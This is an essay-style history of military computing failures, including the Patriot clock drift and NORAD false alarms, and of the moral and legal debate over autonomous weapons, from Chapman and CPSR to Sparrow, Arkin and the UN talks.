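On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery protecting the area did not fire. Congress's auditors traced the failure to the way the battery's computer measured time.

The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second. To convert the count into seconds, the computer multiplied it by 0.1, a number that has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals. The computer had 24 bits for the number and dropped the rest, which made each tick wrong by about 0.000000095 seconds. The battery had been running for about 100 hours:

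- 100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 ticks = 3,600,000 ticks
- 3,600,000 × 0.000000095 seconds ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time. After the radar first detected an object, the computer predicted where it would be next and searched only a small window around that point. Because the window was in the wrong place, the computer found nothing there and rejected the first detection as false.

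The prediction depended on the interval between two times, so if both had been wrong by the same amount, the errors would have almost cancelled out. But programmers had improved the conversion in some parts of the software and not in others, which made the fault worse because the computer was comparing a more accurate time with a less accurate one.

Israeli crews had reported the drift two weeks before the attack. The Army finished a correction on 16 February, and it reached Dhahran on the 26th, the day after the attack. Restarting the computer would have cleared the error, but in the meantime the Army warned users about "very long" running times without saying how long that was.

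The case supports Parnas's account of how software becomes reliable. The designers had expected crews to move the Patriot often and run it for short periods, mainly against aircraft, and the fault appeared only when soldiers used the system differently. A war of several weeks left almost enough time to find and correct the error, but a nuclear war would have left none.

The Patriot failure is much weaker evidence about whether SDI was possible. The Patriot was a different weapon, and one battery failing to fire is a much smaller failure than the collapse of a national network. An orbiting defence would have run continuously for years, so the regular simulated attacks that the Eastport panel wanted would probably have exposed a drifting clock. It is also uncertain whether a working Patriot would have saved the soldiers, since analysts still disagree about how many Scud warheads the Patriots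 destroyed.

### False alarms and launch on warning

CPSR's members first came together over the fear that a computer error could start a nuclear war, a fear older than SDI. Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, made the most careful study of that risk, which appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 1987 and in *Computers in Battle*.

Borning described two well-documented failures at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America. In one, on 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet missile attack because data from a test had entered the live warning system. Fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked directly with the radars and satellites, which showed no attack, and ended the alert after about six minutes.

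On 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, and then 220. Bomber crews started their engines. The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD continually sent messages reporting zero missiles to confirm that its communication lines were working. The chip occasionally replaced a zero with a two. The messages lacked a proper check for such errors, although commercial systems routinely had one. The fault returned three days later while engineers were looking for it.

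Lesser alarms were common. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported in 1980 that 147 alarms in 18 months had been serious enough for officers to evaluate whether they might be an attack. NORAD's later figures give 1,152 such evaluations from 1977 to 1984, or nearly three a week. Most were not computer failures. A satellite might have detected a forest fire or a missile test, and it was the officers' job to evaluate such signals.

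The Pentagon's defenders found this record reassuring. People caught every error because they could compare independent sources. A broken chip may put missiles on a screen, but it cannot make satellites and radars detect them too. A Soviet officer also caught a false alarm in September 1983, when a satellite system misidentified sunlight on clouds as the exhaust of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that the United States would begin a war with only five missiles, and he reported a malfunction.

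These are real successes, but a run of 1,152 correct judgements is statistically compatible with an error rate as high as one in 380. A wrong judgement at that stage would not have launched anything by itself, since the alarm would then have gone to senior commanders and the president. However, most of the alarms occurred when neither side expected war. During a crisis, officers would have more reason to believe an alarm, and each side's precautions could look to the other like preparations for an attack.

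The danger also depends on what a government plans to do with a warning. If it intends to wait until warheads land, a false alarm becomes clear when none arrive. Under a policy of launch on warning, it fires its missiles before the enemy's arrive, which leaves little time for checking. A missile from the Soviet Union would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine could have taken less than 15. Detecting the attack, evaluating the warning and transmitting orders would have used up much of that time. Supporters of launch on warning had a serious argument that missiles in silos might not survive if a president waited. Submarines at sea weakened that argument, since they could retaliate after an attack.

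Cliff Johnson, who was probably Chapman's 1988 co-author, asked in the RISKS forum in August 1985 whether a computer could declare war. He also sued the Secretary of Defense over launch on warning, arguing that it transferred a constitutional power to machines, but he lost the case.

CPSR's speakers linked this fear to SDI by calling the shield "an armed early warning system". A missile burns its engines for only a few minutes, so weapons meant to hit it in that period would have to fire almost at once, with little or no human involvement. The Eastport panel reasonably replied that its proposed space weapons could not damage anything on the ground, so a false alarm would not by itself destroy a city, and that better sensors might give people more time to decide whether to retaliate. An indirect risk remained, because a defence that opened fire by mistake during a crisis could destroy a satellite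 or a peaceful rocket, and the other side might take this for the start of a war.

### Golden Dome and human control of nuclear weapons

The United States never built the SDI shield, but President Donald Trump revived the idea in January 2025. That May he presented the plan as Golden Dome, priced it at $175 billion and promised a success rate "very close to 100 percent". Like SDI, the plan calls for interceptors in orbit that would strike missiles soon after launch.

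Much faster computers and cheaper rockets have not changed the geometry of space-based missile defence. The Eastport panel calculated that a weapon with a range of 2,000 km covers about 2.5 per cent of the Earth, so a defender needs roughly 40 in orbit for every one within reach of a single launch site. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2025 that orbiting interceptors alone could cost $161 billion to $542 billion over 20 years, even for a system meant to stop only one or two missiles.

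Missile defence has a much better record than it had in 1985. Israeli and American forces shot down most of the ballistic missiles that Iran fired at Israel in April 2024, which shows that such software can work in combat. But these systems had been in use for years, and their operators could correct mistakes between attacks. The warheads were also conventional, so the few that got through did limited damage. The American system against intercontinental missiles has hit its target in a little over half of its tests since 1999, and the testers knew roughly what was coming. Parnas's argument still applies to a large nuclear attack, and so does the reply that a defence that might not work may still deter one.

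Governments have begun to promise that people will control nuclear weapons. The United States committed in 2022 to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use them, and Britain and France made similar statements. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. None of these statements has any means of verification, and Russia has made no comparable public commitment.

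They also allow extensive use of AI before the decision. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. Software that compares many sensors could catch a fault like the one in 1980 faster than a tired officer would. It could also give a president a confident but mistaken assessment, with only minutes to question it. The officers of 1979 could telephone the radar stations to ask what they saw. Such checks require independent sensors and enough time to consult them, but the United States still keeps the option of launching its missiles before an attack arrives.

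## Autonomous weapons: Chapman's moral and legal case, and the debate since

Chapman objected to automated command mainly on practical grounds, and to weapons that choose their own targets mainly on moral ones. He made the moral objection near the end of his AirLand Battle study in winter 1986 and returned to it in "Thinking About 'Autonomous' Weapons", an article for the CPSR newsletter of fall 1987. His chapter in *Computers in Battle*, "The New Generation of High-Technology Weapons", appeared the same autumn but is hard to find outside the printed book, so the two newsletter articles are the best guide to his views. Latella reprints their most important passages, and a Stanford student project of the mid-1990s summarises other parts of the 1987 article. According to the project's *Conclusion*, Chapman estimated that the Pentagon was spending more than $300 million a year developing autonomous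 weapons.

### The Robotic Ranger

Early in 1987 Chapman showed a journalist a publicity photograph of the Robotic Ranger, an experimental vehicle built by the aerospace company Grumman. *The Divided Mind* (Beers, 1987), a magazine article about AI workers with doubts about military projects, describes the vehicle as having four wheels like a dune buggy's, two barrels like bazookas and a glass video eye on top. The caption advertised "autonomous target acquisition" and the ability to tell friend from foe. Chapman took this to mean that the machine would decide who the enemy was and then open fire. Grumman's representatives replied that a person at the other end of a three-kilometre fibre-optic cable could override the robot's decision.

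The newsletter's fall 1987 issue also carried an article by a contributor named Roth, who ranked computerised weapons by how much they did for themselves. The student project's *History & Development of Autonomous Weapons* gives the steps:

1. **Direct operator control:** a person works the machine by touch.
2. **Teleoperation:** a person controls it from a distance, as with a remotely piloted aircraft.
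3. **Preprogrammed operation:** the machine carries out a fixed set of orders on its own.
4. **Structured control:** cameras or other sensors let it respond in a simple way to its surroundings.
5. **Full autonomy:** in the students' definition, the machine identifies a target, decides whether to fire, and then aims, fires and reloads by itself.

The scale measures how closely a person steers the machine, which is not always the same as who decides to kill. A cruise missile flies itself for hundreds of miles to a target that an officer picked. A landmine has no computer, yet nobody chooses its victim. The Pentagon's 2023 definition, which Bächle and Bareis quote in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), avoids this problem by covering weapons that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

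The Ranger of 1986 had reached only the second step. A committee of experts watched it at Fort Benning, Georgia, that June, and the National Academies' *Assessment of Individual Army Programs* describes a vehicle controlled remotely through a cable. The committee considered the cable a major deficiency because its range was short and the enemy could cut it. It recommended research into secure radio links and suggested better target sensors, so that the vehicle would need less constant contact with its operator. It also approved of the Army's plan to add "a much higher degree of autonomy" later. Grumman's description of its machine was therefore accurate, and Chapman was broadly right about what the Army wanted next.

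An override is also a weaker safeguard than a trigger. If a cable is cut or the operator is distracted, a robot that needs permission to shoot will hold its fire, but one that shoots unless somebody objects will go ahead.

### The case for sending machines

Ejner Fulsang worked for Odetics, a Californian company that made walking robots. In *Robots on the Battlefield* (1985), he argued that the number of Americans aged 18 to 25, who supplied most recruits, would fall by 20 per cent by 2000. The Warsaw Pact had more troops and weapons than NATO. Robots might be cheap enough to build in large numbers, and they relied on advanced computing, which the Soviet Union was least able to copy. An army could also use them to meet the first attack, perhaps a nuclear or chemical one, because they were "a resource we can afford to lose".

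Chapman accepted much of this background. According to his 1987 article, the number of American males aged 15 to 19 had dropped from 10.7 million in 1980 to about 8.6 million, figures that the student project's *Arguments For* repeats. He put Soviet computing five to seven years behind the West's. The Academies' committee added a reason that ought to have appealed to CPSR. It thought large numbers of cheap anti-tank robots could profoundly affect American nuclear strategy, presumably because NATO relied on nuclear weapons to deter a tank invasion it might not otherwise be able to stop.

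Fulsang expected that many years would pass before anyone allowed a robot to hunt and kill with complete autonomy. Yet he wanted a single officer, already leading a company or platoon, to handle a squad of robots that might not meet their operators for days or weeks. It is hard to see how that officer could have checked each target. Fulsang also called military tactics "relatively simple and straightforward" compared with other uses of AI, the opposite of Chapman's view of war.

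Two of these arguments soon lost their force. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and the United States cut its forces by about a third over the following decade, so it needed fewer recruits. The argument about casualties did not depend on the Cold War. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an influential call for a ban, acknowledged that armies valued such weapons because the weapons needed fewer people, put fewer soldiers at risk and reacted faster. Ukraine's use of drones to make up for its shortage of soldiers in a war against a larger army has since revived the other two arguments.

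### Soldiers at the mercy of their machines

Chapman quoted General William Westmoreland, who had commanded American forces in Vietnam and was confident that the public would applaud inventions that "replace wherever possible the man with the machine". Chapman argued that this policy left soldiers "at the mercy of the reliability of complex high technology weapons systems", with less and less control over their own fate.

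This is a weak objection to robots that fight in a soldier's place. A soldier who stays behind while a robot crosses a minefield has less control over events but a much better chance of surviving, and infantrymen under artillery fire never had much control over their fate either. The objection is stronger for people who fight alongside automated weapons. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen on their own side. The Defense Science Board later found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. The crews could override the computer, but they had only seconds to do so and little reason to think it was wrong.

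### A killer that nobody can punish

In the best-known passage of his writing on weapons, from the AirLand Battle study, Chapman called sending people to kill and die because of a machine's decisions "a concentrated form of modern barbarism". He argued that nobody knows how to hold a machine responsible, and that its murders would probably be even more senseless than a person's because it has no motive and feels no remorse. He knew of no demon in history that was "capable of murder but incapable of being punished", and he thought building one might be as irreversible as the invention of nuclear weapons.

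Taken literally, the passage has a problem, because murder requires intent and a machine without motives has none. If intent is unnecessary, the demon is not new, since landmines have long killed people whom nobody selected, and nobody can punish a mine. People usually blame whoever laid the mine, and Chapman needed to explain why they could not also blame whoever deployed a robot.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that a war can be just only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He asked who that would be when a fully autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime. The programmers are hard to blame if they warned the army that the machine might act unexpectedly, since a machine that learns will go beyond what they gave it. The commander ordered the attack but did not choose the target and could not have predicted it.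 Punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such a weapon is unethical. Philosophers call this lack of anyone to hold responsible a "responsibility gap", a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004.

This is a better argument than Chapman's because it shows why blame might not fall on the people behind the machine. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban, makes a version of it, arguing that an autonomous weapon breaks the chain of command because the operator does not determine exactly where, when or against what it uses force.

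Critics answer that Sparrow too quickly rules out holding humans responsible. Beusmans and colleagues, whose work the Stanford students summarised, hold that responsibility remains with the officer who orders the use of a weapon, the operator who uses it, and the designers, who build in the knowledge of what a target looks like. A commander who releases a weapon without knowing what it will attack has already acted recklessly, and courts punish recklessness. The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus examines the responsibility gap and two other common objections, and finds that some of them fail to distinguish autonomous weapons from older ones. He still considers autonomous weapons problematic at present because they are unpredictable.

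If Leveringhaus is right, much of the moral argument becomes a technical one. Engineers might eventually build a weapon that reliably did what its commander expected, and such a weapon would leave no gap in responsibility. Sparrow's argument is strongest against weapons that are neither clearly reliable nor clearly reckless to use, such as one that makes a disastrous mistake after working well for years.

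When a person decides to fire, there is somebody to hold responsible, but people often go unpunished too. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The Stanford students called this a failure of an autonomous weapon, but the Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing while the crew reported that it was diving. The captain decided to fire. The Navy did not punish him, and he later received a medal for his service in command.

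Chapman's point about remorse does not depend on courts. *Crimes of Dispassion*, by Renic and Schwarz, begins with the letters between the philosopher Günther Anders and Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who felt severe guilt over his fairly small part in the bombing of Hiroshima. Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons encourage systematic killing, which devalues the victims and weakens the moral agency of those responsible. On this view, the lack of guilt is dangerous in itself because guilt is one of the things that make people stop killing.

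### Arkin's law-abiding robots

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks a machine's lack of feeling could save civilians. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he pointed out that soldiers commit atrocities out of fear, anger and revenge. He cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can wait until it is sure of a target. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a program that would check every planned attack against the laws of war and the mission's orders, and block any that failed.

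The Arms Control Association describes this results-based reasoning as the main ethical case for autonomous weapons. It requires robots only to be better than the soldiers they replace, not perfect, and it challenges Chapman's claim that machines would kill more senselessly than people. If robots would kill half as many civilians as soldiers do, a ban would lead to civilian deaths that the robots would have prevented.

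Schieman (2022) notes that whether anybody can build such a robot is an empirical question, and doing so may be very difficult. A governor can block an attack on a civilian only if the robot's sensors recognise the person as a civilian. The robot would also have to recognise a soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and an enemy could exploit its rules by pretending to surrender.

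A robot's conduct also depends on who writes its rules. At My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers, the kind of atrocity Arkin wants to prevent. Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, acted without orders when he landed between the troops and some of the survivors and got those survivors out. An obedient robot would not have gone on a rampage, but it would not have intervened either, and if its commanders had classed the villagers as enemies, it would have shot them.

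In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow considered two rounds of this dispute between Arkin and his critics. He conceded that the philosophical basis for calling the weapons evil in themselves was weaker than critics had sometimes claimed, but thought it strong enough to justify a ban. He suggested that even killing in war requires a minimal relationship between the killer and the person killed, which a machine cannot have. Readers who judge weapons only by their results will not accept this argument.

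### The case Chapman planned to bring

Chapman told Beers that the Geneva Conventions already banned these weapons. He had consulted experts in international law, including Telford Taylor, a retired general who had been chief American prosecutor at Nuremberg. Chapman thought his case was strong enough to take to the United Nations and the World Court, and he planned a public campaign.

No case about robots reached the court, and bringing one would have been difficult. Only states can bring cases there, and the United States had recently withdrawn its general consent to be sued, after Nicaragua took it to court for supporting the Contra rebels. The UN General Assembly could have asked the judges for an advisory opinion, a route that peace groups and lawyers later used against nuclear weapons. In 1996 the court advised that using nuclear weapons would generally break the law of war, but it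 could not decide whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence.

Beers does not report which rule Chapman had in mind. It was most likely the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, which is set out in a 1977 addition to the Conventions. In January 1987, a few weeks before Beers's article appeared, Reagan declined to ask the Senate to ratify that addition, although the United States accepts the basic duty as customary law. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics critical of such weapons, considers the argument that the duty rests on people. The law requires the "Parties to the conflict" to distinguish "at all times", and a robot is not a party. But "party" normally refers to a state, and a commander who sends a robot only against combatants may have met the obligation.

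Human Rights Watch relies instead on the Martens Clause, under which "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" protect people where no specific treaty does. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would violate both. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can outlaw a weapon by itself. Campaigners have put most of their effort into a new treaty, which they would hardly need if Chapman's reading of existing law were firmly established.

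### From campaign to negotiations

Human Rights Watch, ICRAC and five other organisations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in October 2012. It has grown to more than 250 organisations in over 70 countries, according to Stop Killer Robots' *The story so far*. Supporters have tried to keep its target narrow. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who supports the campaign, excludes anti-missile systems in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, because they aim at missiles rather than people. That distinction is less clear in practice, as the deaths of the three airmen in 2003 show.

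The Pentagon issued its own policy in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces receive them, but the deputy secretary can waive the review in an emergency. According to Scientific American's *Don't Let Robots Pull the Trigger*, the United States has told other governments that its policy already keeps people in control and that early regulation could hold back useful research. The first claim goes further than the policy's wording, which does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack.

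Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under a UN convention on especially harmful weapons. Scientific American reports that the convention works by consensus, and that opposition from the United States, Russia and a few others long kept the talks from drafting a ban. The Science Diplomat (November 2026), in "U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty", reported that governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to draw up a text, but the governments left open whether it will be binding. According to the same article, the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Chapman hoped for this kind of international process in 1987, although the UN talks started from the premise that existing law might not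 be enough.

### If war is too lethal for people

Chapman ended his 1987 article by calling for much more than a ban on one kind of weapon. If modern arms have made war "too lethal even for humans to fight", he argued, people should see the "deep, fundamental irrationality" of how their countries seek security, and should spend their money and talent on peace.

In *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (1993), Will Warner, a reviewer for *Technology Review*, rejected a similar argument by the writer Manuel De Landa. Warner wrote that the realistic alternative to high-technology war was low-technology war, "war with spears or clubs or fists", and that armies should use robots if they could spare soldiers. He admitted that a country able to fight with few losses of its own might do so recklessly.

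Warner's reply is a good argument against expecting one country to give up robots by itself. But Chapman was criticising the system, and a system can be irrational even when every member acts sensibly. Each side may be safer with robots whatever the other does, yet both may be worse off than if neither had built them. An agreement could then help both, if each could check that the other was keeping it. Checking is difficult with autonomous weapons, because a software update can turn a remotely controlled drone into one that picks its own targets. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has a more modest aim than Chapman had, because its proposed treaty would let states fight with other weapons.

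### Who read Chapman?

The similarities between Chapman's arguments and later ones do not prove that later writers learned from him. Others had raised the issue before he did. The student project's *Bibliography* lists a June 1984 *Newsweek* article on "killer robots" and a January 1985 piece in the computer magazine *Byte*, "Autonomous Weapons and Human Responsibility", which appeared a year before the demon passage. The idea that a machine cannot bear blame is also obvious enough for several people to have reached it independently.

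The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaigners Kit* (2020) credits roboticists and AI experts with first raising the alarm, "more than a decade ago". This overlooks CPSR, which raised it about twenty years earlier.

Apart from historians, most people known to have used Chapman's writing on weapons had some connection with him or with CPSR. Latella, who applied Chapman's warnings about remote killing to drones in 2011, was his friend. The Stanford project appeared on the course website of Eric Roberts, CPSR's former president.

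Lucy Suchman is the clearest personal link between CPSR and the present movement. She helped found CPSR and sat on its board from 1982 to 1990, according to AI Now Institute's *Lucy Suchman*, and she later joined ICRAC, one of the campaign's founding organisations. Beers interviewed her for the same article as Chapman, and she told him that working on a project partly funded by DARPA troubled her, even though it had no immediate use in weapons. In Tech Policy Press' *AI and National Security*, she calls the Strategic Computing Initiative "very similar to many of the things that are going on today". In March 2026 she lectured at the University of Texas at Austin, where Chapman had taught, on the limits of AI in war, according to UT Austin School of Information's *Guest Lecturer Dr. Lucy Suchman Warns of Risks of AI* (2026).

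Suchman's arguments have more in common with the *Bulletin* article she co-wrote in 1984 than with Chapman's demon. She criticises armed forces for treating the ambiguities of real situations as noise, and in *Intervening in the 'rise' of the lethal autonomous weapon* she calls for human deliberation "at the heart of matters of life and death". Sparrow also belongs to ICRAC, but he published his argument about responsibility in 2007, two years before he helped to found the group.
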